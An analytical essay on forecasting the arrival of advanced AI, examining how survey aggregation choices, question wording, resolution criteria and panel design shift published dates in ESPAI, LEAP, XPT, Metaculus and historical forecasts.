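Three months later the dates moved much further. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert these figures into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August distribution was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. The December 2025 model had assumed a smaller speed-up, which had helped push the dates back by years.

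To isolate the effect of the report, the forecasters kept their old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7. In the remaining futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This comes close to changing the evidence while holding the assumptions fixed, but the old model had treated those futures as very unlikely, which is also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later again. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028.

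Outsiders can't check the number behind the shift. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR's range is also wide. Attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to AI on a logarithmic scale reproduces the 1.7. The same calculation at the low end of the range gives only about 1.2, no more than the forecasters' figure for May.

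The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He argues that many people were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, much of the November movement reflects old evidence that forecasters had underweighted.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend. He reports that AI used inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than the benchmark extrapolations imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict. His data include little from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail, while METR's estimate covers only Anthropic. Both could therefore be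 right about the companies they describe, but a forecaster still has to choose which trend to use in the model.

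## How the analysis of the answers changes the published year

A survey's published date depends partly on how the answers are combined. The 2023 ESPAI combined the answers of 1,714 people to get 2047 as its date for AI that can do all tasks (HLMI). Other reasonable ways of combining the same answers give different years.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, but because there are two answer formats, the pairs do not all use the same years. To average the answers, an analyst needs a probability for every year from each respondent, so must draw a curve through or near each respondent's three points.

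Grace and colleagues use gamma curves, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and rise towards 100 percent. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. For every respondent, a computer looks for the shape and scale that make

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible. Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the person's three probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the matching numbers of years, and F(t) is the height of the curve after t years. The analysts then average the heights of all the curves in each year to get the curve from which they read the published date.

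A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly, but usually not through three. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found that the fitted curve often matches two of a person's answers and gives almost no weight to the third. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve changed this to 99.98 percent. In the fitting formula, that error counts no more than changing 50 percent to 60, although it removes almost all of the person's remaining doubt. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15 percent of the fits are extremely poor.

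He tried a formula that penalizes such errors more heavily, and "flexible" curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the averaged curve much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The flexible curves come from a commercial tool that he developed, and their mathematics is proprietary, but this is a less serious drawback because they made little difference.

### Averaging three people

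The choice of average has a larger effect. Suppose three people's answers lie exactly on gamma curves, so that fitting adds no error. The table shows how many years each person thinks will pass before the chance of a milestone reaches 20, 50 and 80 percent, followed by the results of two ways of combining their curves.

| Chance | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Mean of the curves | Median of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
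| 20% | 3 years | 13 years | 64 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 40 years | 200 years | 36 years | 40 years |
| 80% | 23 years | 93 years | 464 years | 173 years | 93 years |

The median is Ben's curve, because his is always in the middle. The mean reaches 20 percent before Ben's curve does, because Ada is nearly certain of an early date. But it takes 80 years longer than Ben's to reach 80 percent, because Cleo remains doubtful long after the other two are almost certain.

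If Cleo changes her 50 percent answer from 200 years to 2,000 and raises her other answers in proportion, the median doesn't change. The mean curve crosses 50 percent after 44 years instead of 36, and 80 percent after about 1,470 years instead of 173. One extreme respondent out of three therefore shifts the upper end of the mean curve far more than its middle.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense for a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. Cleo's view then deserves a third of the weight, and the averaged forecast, including its long tail, is a fair summary of what the reader should believe. The median describes the middle of the group and doesn't reflect how far the outliers are from it.

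A few extreme answers would make a simple average of the years useless. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations (FAOL) was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. With fewer than 400 answers, about three answers of "never", each coded as 100 million years, are enough to produce that mean.

Adamczewski also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. The ordinary average of 0.1 percent and 10 percent is about 5 percent, while the geometric method gives 1 percent. But a single answer of 0 or 100 percent forces the result to 0 or 100, and many respondents gave such answers. When he capped the extremes to avoid this, he found that the ordinary average resembles a geometric one that treats every probability below 10 percent as 10 and every probability above 90 as 90. This disregards a lot of information,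 since the survey asks half its respondents for the years when they think the probability will reach 10 and 90 percent.

### The reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski made three changes that affect the dates. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones, and took the median of the curves instead of the mean. These are AI Impacts' figures for his version and for the original method:

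| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

When he ran the original method, he got 2110 instead of the published 2116 as the 50 percent date for occupations. This difference is small compared with the others in the table.

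Pooling the answers about tasks and occupations accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept the two apart, his other changes barely moved either 50 percent date. Using the median instead of the mean mainly affects the ends of the curve. Under the original method, the chance of automating all occupations does not reach 80 percent until 2843, because a minority of very doubtful respondents keep the average low for centuries. In the pooled version, the 80 percent date is 2103, which is earlier than the original 80 percent date for tasks alone.

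With the original method, the 20 and 80 percent dates are 79 years apart for tasks and 792 years apart for occupations. When the two groups are pooled, the dates are only 55 years apart, 2048 and 2103, so the combined forecast looks more certain than either group's alone, even though the groups disagree by more than sixty years. The narrow range comes from using the median, which is the choice Adamczewski trusts least. He rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low", and chose it mainly for convenience, since it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

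He is moderately confident about pooling. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the organizers do, and that at present they remember the date for tasks. He checked 20 articles that cite the survey, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. He adds that the original analysts already pool the two answer formats, which also produce different results.

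Combining the dates for tasks and occupations is not quite like combining the question formats, because respondents may not consider tasks and occupations the same milestone. If they don't, 2073 is not a forecast for any particular event. The year also depends on weighting the two equally, and giving more weight to tasks would make it earlier. Most importantly, readers who see only 2073 will not learn how much the wording of the question matters. Publishing both dates seems better, even if some people quote only the one they like.

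Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the survey's authors, announced the reanalysis in December 2024. His AI Impacts post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, recommends it but adds no separate estimate. So there is only one reanalysis of these data, though Adamczewski's code is public and anyone can try other analysis choices.

### Dates after 2100

The fixed-years format asks about no more than 50 years ahead, which in 2023 meant 2073. For occupations, the median answers in that format were 0 percent within 10 years, 2 percent within 20 and 10 percent within 50. If a respondent gave those answers, the year in which her probability reaches 50 percent must come from the part of the curve beyond her last answer.

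The published year depends on the type of curve fitted to the answers. The table shows three standard curves drawn through the 20-year and 50-year answers of a person who gave exactly these median answers. All three give a probability of less than 1 percent for the first ten years, so they fit her answers about equally well.

| Type of curve | Chance by 2116 | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 28% | about 2165 |
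| Gamma | 26% | about 2180 |
| Log-normal | 22% | about 2250 |

Her answers give no reason to prefer 2165 to 2250. But the three curves are still close together in 2116, which helps explain why Adamczewski could change the type of curve without moving the average much. The small effect on the group's date does not show that the curves match what each person believes about the next century.

All three curves also eventually rise to 100 percent, so using any of them means assuming that full automation will happen. A respondent who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will never be possible could give the same answers of 0, 2 and 10 percent. Her true curve would level off at 40 percent and have no median date, but the analysis would assign her one late in the next century. The fixed-years format gives her no way to report this doubt, because it includes no question about whether full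 automation will ever happen.

People who answered in the fixed-probabilities format could write "never", and they named distant years themselves. Their median answers for occupations were 40 years for a 10 percent chance, 70 for 50 percent and 100 for 90 percent. About one in seven gave 200 years or more for 50 percent. So some respondents expect to wait until the twenty-second century, and the published 2116 combines their stated dates with dates taken from the curves for everyone else. An analyst who wanted to avoid combining the two could report only the chance by 2073.

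### The disagreement behind one year

In the pooled data, a quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1 percent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25 to 100 percent. Adamczewski considers showing this spread one of the most valuable changes in his analysis, and it is the change he is most confident about.

Some of the spread exists because the pool includes people who read different questions, but people who read the same question also disagreed. Respondents who were asked in the fixed-years format for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30 percent. About 15 percent of them gave 4 percent or less, and another 15 percent gave 75 percent or more.

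Researchers may not realize how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 percent answered "a lot", and 44 percent answered "not much".

For occupations, Adamczewski found that the probabilities given for years around 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 percent. An average of about 50 percent therefore matches hardly anyone's answer. The median is not much better, because if the clusters are similar in size, a few people changing their answers can shift it from one cluster to the other.

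Some of the disagreement is associated with where respondents studied. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those educated in North America, and the Asian group's dates were again significantly earlier in 2022 and 2023. For 2023, Grace and colleagues report that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Because the comparison group changed, the two figures don't show that the gap shrank.

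Nobody has explained the regional difference. Experience does not seem to explain it, because neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI dates in 2023. However, those comparisons used only about 200 people each and could have missed a moderate effect. Whatever its cause, the difference makes the published date depend on who publishes at the conferences. People educated in Asia made up about 39 percent of the respondents whose region is known. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise their share to about 46 percent and, at a difference of 11 years, make the HLMI date a little under one year earlier. Uneven participation by region is therefore a minor problem compared with the wording of the question.

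### What a larger sample cannot fix

The graphs in the 2023 paper show a 95 percent confidence interval as a narrow band around the average curve. A computer calculates this interval by drawing many new samples from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the average changes from one sample to the next. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

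A standard formula from statistics shows what more respondents can and cannot do. Suppose there is a date that a forecaster who made the best use of everything known in 2023 would have given. If respondents' dates miss it by b years on average, and scatter around their own average with standard deviation σ, then the expected squared error of the average of n independent answers is

b² + σ²/n.

The second term shrinks as the sample grows, but the first does not depend on n. Suppose the shared error is 10 years and the scatter is 40 years, both invented figures. One respondent chosen at random would typically be off by about 41 years. The average of 100 respondents would typically be off by 10.8 years, the average of 461 (the number who dated HLMI in 2022) by 10.2, and the average of 1,714 by 10.05. Adding respondents beyond the first 100 would therefore reduce the typical error by less than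 a year.

The shared error b cannot be estimated from the answers alone, because an error that everyone shares looks like agreement. Comparing answers to different versions of the question gives a minimum for b. In 2023 the two answer formats produced HLMI dates 17 years apart, so at least one format missed the best date by eight and a half years or more. If tasks and occupations are the same milestone, the date for at least one of them was off by more than 34 years. By comparison, the sampling error for HLMI would be about one year if the answers had a scatter of 40 years.

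Other errors affect every version of the question equally, so comparing versions cannot detect them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Inviting more AI researchers would not correct this, nor would it correct the shortage of groups that keep responding at the same low rate. In the 2023 sample, Grace and colleagues found that researchers working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among people who did not respond. Publication delays also make the answers to every version equally out of date. According to Portfolio, the answers from the 2024 round were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

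### Katja Grace's defence of rough estimates

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, lists "inconsistent and unreliable" expert predictions first among the survey's limitations in the AI Impacts FAQ. She adds that disagreement among individuals does not indicate how accurate the group is. But her own paper states that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the aggregate is not an accurate guide.

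She gives two reasons for publishing the answers anyway. One is that they can disprove claims about what researchers think, such as the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. The same argument applies to dates. Even in the version that produced the latest dates, with occupations and fixed years, about one respondent in seven gave full automation a chance of 30 percent or more within 20 years, so serious researchers don't all dismiss the idea. They don't all think it is close either, since half of the respondents to that version gave 2 percent or less.

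Her other reason, that policymakers have to guess anyway, depends on the claim that many fairly well-informed people often guess better than whoever is in charge. The formula partly supports this claim. An official who shares the researchers' errors and adds his own would typically do much worse than their average, like the single respondent who is off by 41 years. If his errors differ from theirs, he might do better or worse, and the survey can't show which.

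But these rough estimates vary widely with how the question is asked. The median respondent put the chance that tasks would be automated by 2043 at 30 percent in one format and 50 percent in the other. For occupations, the median chance by 2043 was 2 percent in the fixed-years format, and in the fixed-probabilities format the median respondent expected the chance to reach 10 percent only in 2063. A government deciding whether to redesign its schools or pensions before 2043 might reasonably act on a 50 percent chance and ignore a 2 percent one.

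Grace recommends treating the forecasts as a reason for urgent and more careful analysis, rather than acting on the exact numbers. The data support that recommendation, but they don't support using 2047 as a planning date, even with a generous margin, because the margin would have to include both the next decade and the next century.

ESPAI offered its 2023 respondents $50 each. At that rate, another thousand answers to the same question would cost up to $50,000 and, according to the formula, barely reduce the error. Varying the question among the existing respondents would cost little and probably teach the organizers more.

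## Expert panels and forecasting platforms: definitions and resolution criteria

ESPAI surveys most of its respondents only once and pays them the same whatever they answer. Expert panels and forecasting platforms question the same people repeatedly, collect written reasons and recruit forecasters with good track records. They also set resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether and when a forecast came true. When better forecasters answer better-defined questions, their forecasts ought to depend less on the exact wording.

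*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025, along with members of the public and a group of superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their written explanations averaged 92 words.

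Asking the same people again shows who changed their mind, which two separate samples cannot show. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15 percent of the people who answered both times raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11 percent lowered it by as much.

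Misreadings of a question are easier to find when panelists give written reasons for their forecasts. The institute excluded one early question, about students' use of AI, from its analysis because so many panelists had misunderstood it.

Even careful, skilled panelists can still be influenced by a number in the question. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, panelists saw a baseline of 2 percent, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. Murphy and colleagues present the median expert forecast of 18 percent as roughly four times the current level, but it was nine times the baseline panelists saw. It is impossible to tell from the published answers whether panelists would have stayed at 18 percent or gone much higher with the newer baseline.

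Two ESPAI respondents who give different dates for "every task" may disagree about AI or about what counts as a task. Detailed resolution criteria reduce the second kind of disagreement. But they also make the date specific to those criteria, which people usually omit when they quote the date.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophes and related developments. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts and could revise them until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their answers about advanced AI and AGI. The numbers in brackets in the table show how many people answered.

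| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 3% (12–15) | 9% (5) |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |

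"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Someone also had to test the system and make it publicly known. In the Bostrom question, the sole judge was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length about machine intelligence.

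Some of these numbers come from very few people. The AI experts' date of 2046 is the median of nine forecasts, and the 46 percent for 2050 comes from five. The superforecasters' range for advanced AI, from a 5 percent chance by 2035 to a 95 percent chance by 2120, is more informative than the single date of 2060.

The institute's follow-up survey, which ran between November 2022 and February 2023, produced much lower forecasts than the tournament answers imply. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070. In the follow-up, they gave AGI by 2070 only a 13 percent chance. For all experts, the figures are 61 percent from the tournament and 25 percent from the follow-up. ChatGPT was released as the follow-up began, which should have raised the follow-up forecasts.

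Different definitions explain part of the drop. The follow-up defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation, and Bostrom might well affirm AGI before that happens. The follow-up also drew more than twice as many superforecasters and, unlike the original, offered no reward for accuracy.

In the follow-up survey, about 26 percent of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or more, but about 38 percent agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which means by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36 and 61 percent. The two extra years cannot account for these gaps. Unless people had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they read the statement, about nine superforecasters and fifteen experts called AGI likely in one format and unlikely in the other. Evidently, a record of accurate forecasts doesn't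 protect people from framing effects.

As participants deliberated over the course of the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38 percent, while that of the AI experts rose by 35 percent. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42 percent for the superforecasters and more than tripled for the AI experts. Only nine experts answered one question and five the other, so one person changing their mind could have produced the increase. The results are therefore weak evidence that discussion makes experts disagree more.

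The convergence among superforecasters is based on about thirty people and is more solid, but it has at least two possible causes. They may have learned from each other's arguments, or they may have drifted towards the middle of the group. The tournament's scoring encouraged such drift. Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to be paid, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for distant questions, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives forecasters with unusual views a reason not to report them.

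### Two definitions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. It has two long-running questions about general AI, and people quote the date from either one as the Metaculus forecast for AGI.

The question about the first "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy text-based Turing test, work out what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the first "general AI system" requires passing a longer Turing test that includes images and audio, as well as expert knowledge in many fields, strong programming and the ability to control a robot to assemble a model car from instructions.

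Hadshar gives the medians for October 2022, and Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gives those for late July 2026.

| Metaculus question | Median in October 2022 | Median in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 2028 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | 2040 | October 2032 |

The choice of question changed the forecast date by twelve years in 2022 and changes it by about four now. The two questions describe different events, and the harder one has the later date, as it should, so the gap is not a framing effect. But someone who reads only that "Metaculus expects AGI in 2028" will not know that the forecast is for a system that doesn't have to be able to handle physical objects.

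The forecast date for the weaker milestone has stayed in the same year, while the date for the stronger one has moved eight years earlier. Forecasters may have got the weaker one about right in 2022. The criteria may also be keeping its date from moving earlier. AI companies have little to gain from proving that their best model can learn an Atari game from the 1980s, and a system that could pass all four tests does not count until somebody shows that it can. If so, forecasters are partly predicting when someone will run the tests, which is a common drawback of criteria precise enough to prevent arguments.

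According to Hadshar's comparison, the tournament's criteria for advanced AI were stricter than Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI and looser than its criteria for the first general AI system. A consistent Metaculus forecaster in October 2022 would therefore have dated the tournament's milestone between 2028 and 2040. The tournament's experts forecast 2046, and its superforecasters forecast 2060. Differences in definition cannot explain these later dates, so they must come from who answered and how the organizers asked. Metaculus users choose the questions that interest them, and those who choose AGI questions may be the ones who expect it soon.

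### LEAP's AGI date and its condition

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labor (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

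Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then said when they would expect this, assuming it happens. The median chance was 80 percent for both experts and superforecasters. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The unconditional chance for a given year is the conditional chance multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' conditional answers were 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplied by 0.8, their chance of arrival before 2100, these become 20, 40 and 60 percent. Their unconditional forecast reaches 50 percent when the conditional one reaches 62.5 percent (50/0.8), which is at about 2057 by linear interpolation. The superforecasters' unconditional chance by 2047, their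 published median, is also 40 percent, so their unconditional median is later than 2047.

Asking people to assume that AGI will arrive before 2100 shifts the forecast date more when they doubt it more. In the table, the experts' conditional answers stay the same and only the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 changes.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Conditional chance needed | Unconditional median date |
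|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2050 |
| 90% | 56% | 2053 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2057 |
| 67% | 75% | 2065 |
| 50% | 100% | 2100 |
| 40% | none is high enough | after 2100, or never |

A panelist in the last row thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century, but she still contributes an ordinary-looking 2050 to the published median. The 2057 figure is an approximation because it combines the median probability and the median date as if one person had given both, when they almost certainly came from different experts. Combining each panelist's two answers before taking the median would give a better figure.

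ESPAI's dates are unconditional, so the 2042 that its 2024 round gave for all tasks is comparable with LEAP's unconditional date of 2057. That makes the gap fifteen years rather than eight. LEAP's date is later even though its milestone looks easier in several ways. It leaves out physical work and a tenth of the remaining tasks, and it allows AI to cost five times as much as people, while under ESPAI's definition machines must do everything more cheaply. LEAP's milestone is harder in other ways, because the work must be better than most professionals produce, the product must be on the market, and a majority of panelists must accept that it qualifies. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers. With so many differences, the fifteen-year gap can't be traced to any one of them.

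A footnote in the institute's summary gives a second definition of the milestone: AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best lawyer in a country is much better than one at the 90th percentile. Panelists presumably answered the detailed version, so a journalist who copies the footnote will report 2050 as the forecast for a harder milestone than the one the panelists considered.

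A panel can resolve the question in principle, but its members still have to judge whether AI outperforms strong professionals at 90 percent of the tasks in every office job. If they are slow to agree that it does, the resolution date will be later than the date the technology arrived. The institute plans to run LEAP until 2028, so it would also have to reassemble a panel decades later to resolve the question.

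### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP's first wave used a similar device for a nearer date, and it led to a public correction. Panelists read three scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them.

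Respondents then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average answer was 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow.

In the 10 November 2025 version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Just before that, they described the question as a forecast of whether the average panelist would choose each scenario. The question asked for a share of people, not a probability, so neither description matches it. The institute's announcement on a public forum also dropped the words about the closest match and reported simply a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

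In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised several objections, the first about the choice of scenarios. Panelists had to choose among three and could not reject them all, so someone who expected AI to stall completely had to count that future as "slow progress", even though that scenario includes robots not yet found in ordinary homes. Bouchard noted that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, predicted a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Setting the lowest option that high could make faster progress seem normal and bias every answer upwards.

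Bouchard overstates how advanced the slow scenario is by calling it nearly AGI or AGI outright. In that scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways, and its novels need heavy rewriting. But Bouchard is right about the missing option. The 28 percent figure combines futures that resemble the description with futures in which much less happens, so it is a poor measure of how likely the described level of progress is.

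One of the paper's authors replied on the forum in a personal capacity. The author argued that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that a complete set of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some people had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. That complaint supports the critics' case as much as the institute's, since it means that readers of the same description disagreed about whether it lay in the past or well in the future.

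The author agreed that the results should have carried the "best matching" qualifier and promised to add it, but defended presenting them as probabilities. Bouchard objected to that too. Someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of panelists will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30, as someone who is 99 percent sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote does not mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning.

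The size of the error depends on how panelists expect each other to behave. Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share she expects to choose it if it does not. On average she should then expect a share of

pa + (1 − p)b.

Different values of a and b turn the same answer of 23 percent into very different beliefs.

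| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The share equals the probability only if the panel is unanimous and always right. With ordinary disagreement among panelists, the true probability is probably lower than 23 percent, but it could be higher, and LEAP did not collect the numbers needed to calculate it.

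A panelist's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The panelist in the second row expects a share of either 90 or 10 percent. The institute penalizes the square of her error, so her best answer is her probability-weighted average, 23 percent. If it penalized the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 10 percent. Few people would work this out after reading several pages of scenarios, and many may have given their probability of rapid progress instead, as at least one superforecaster later admitted doing. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions, and rewording the report cannot separate them.

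The institute gave sensible reasons for asking indirectly. People may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would leave a direct question with no answer to score. A count of panelists can be scored, so the institute can reward accuracy. It also trusts a whole panel's judgment more than that of one stubborn member. But LEAP could have asked the direct question as well. Readers of an expert survey mostly want to know what the experts believe about AI, and the direct question is better for that even if nobody can score it.

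By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and its announcement. The new text states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. One author maintained that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, which draw on many other questions. Most of LEAP's questions resolve on public data, and some already have answers, including a set on which AI outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The author's defence is reasonable for the paper as a whole, but the scenario question came closest to asking how fast AI will advance overall.

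A separate survey of economists and AI professionals, run from October 2025 to February 2026, included a clearer version of the question. It asked for the probability that a given scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel in 2030. Respondents now give a real probability, and a few dissenting panelists no longer change the answer. Respondents must still guess what other people will think, and the three options remain.

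Bouchard also cited the experiment in which example odds changed the public's estimates of extinction risk by a huge factor. The author replied that this was mainly a problem of measuring very small probabilities, but agreed that framing always matters and wrote that LEAP was running its own framing tests and would report the results later. The institute's summary of the timelines wave six months later includes no such results, and the institute does not seem to have published any since.

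LEAP could easily test the scenarios by showing half of its panelists a fourth option in which AI hardly improves after 2025. Panelists who would otherwise count stagnation as slow progress should move that share to the new option and leave their other answers unchanged. If the shares for moderate and rapid progress also fell, part of the 23 percent would be due to the number of options offered.

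## The record of forecasts that have come due

The oldest known survey about human-level AI dates from 1972, so its forecasts can be compared with more than fifty years of results. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Michie wrote little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

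The respondents who chose 20 years had been proved wrong by 1992. The median answer, 50 years, came due in 2022, when ESPAI's respondents still put HLMI 38 years away. The median forecast from 1972 was therefore too early, but nobody can say by how much until people agree that such a system exists. If one arrived in 2032, the forecast would have been ten years short over a span of sixty, a fairly small error for one made before the personal computer. Grace notes in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost all later surveys gave shorter waits, of thirty to forty years. However, the 1972 poll seems to have offered only five answers, so some people who expected 35 years may have chosen 50.

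These answers don't fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism, which rests on what a few of them said in public. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. AI Impacts concludes in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that public predictions made before 1980 look more optimistic than later ones, but the larger early survey does not. There are only six of these early public predictions, and people who volunteer a date probably have more exciting views than people who answer a poll.

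### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Most of what people believe about the record of AI forecasts comes from one collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the year by which the predictor gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, if there was one, the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and his own judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years".

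Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 AI predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the experts' predictions (34 percent) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 39 percent of the non-experts'. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no more useful than those of amateurs, since they looked just like them and like past failures.

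The resemblance between current forecasts and past failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put human-level AI less than 42 years away, so a list of failures leaves out most long forecasts. It is therefore unsurprising that the failures clustered at a few decades or less.

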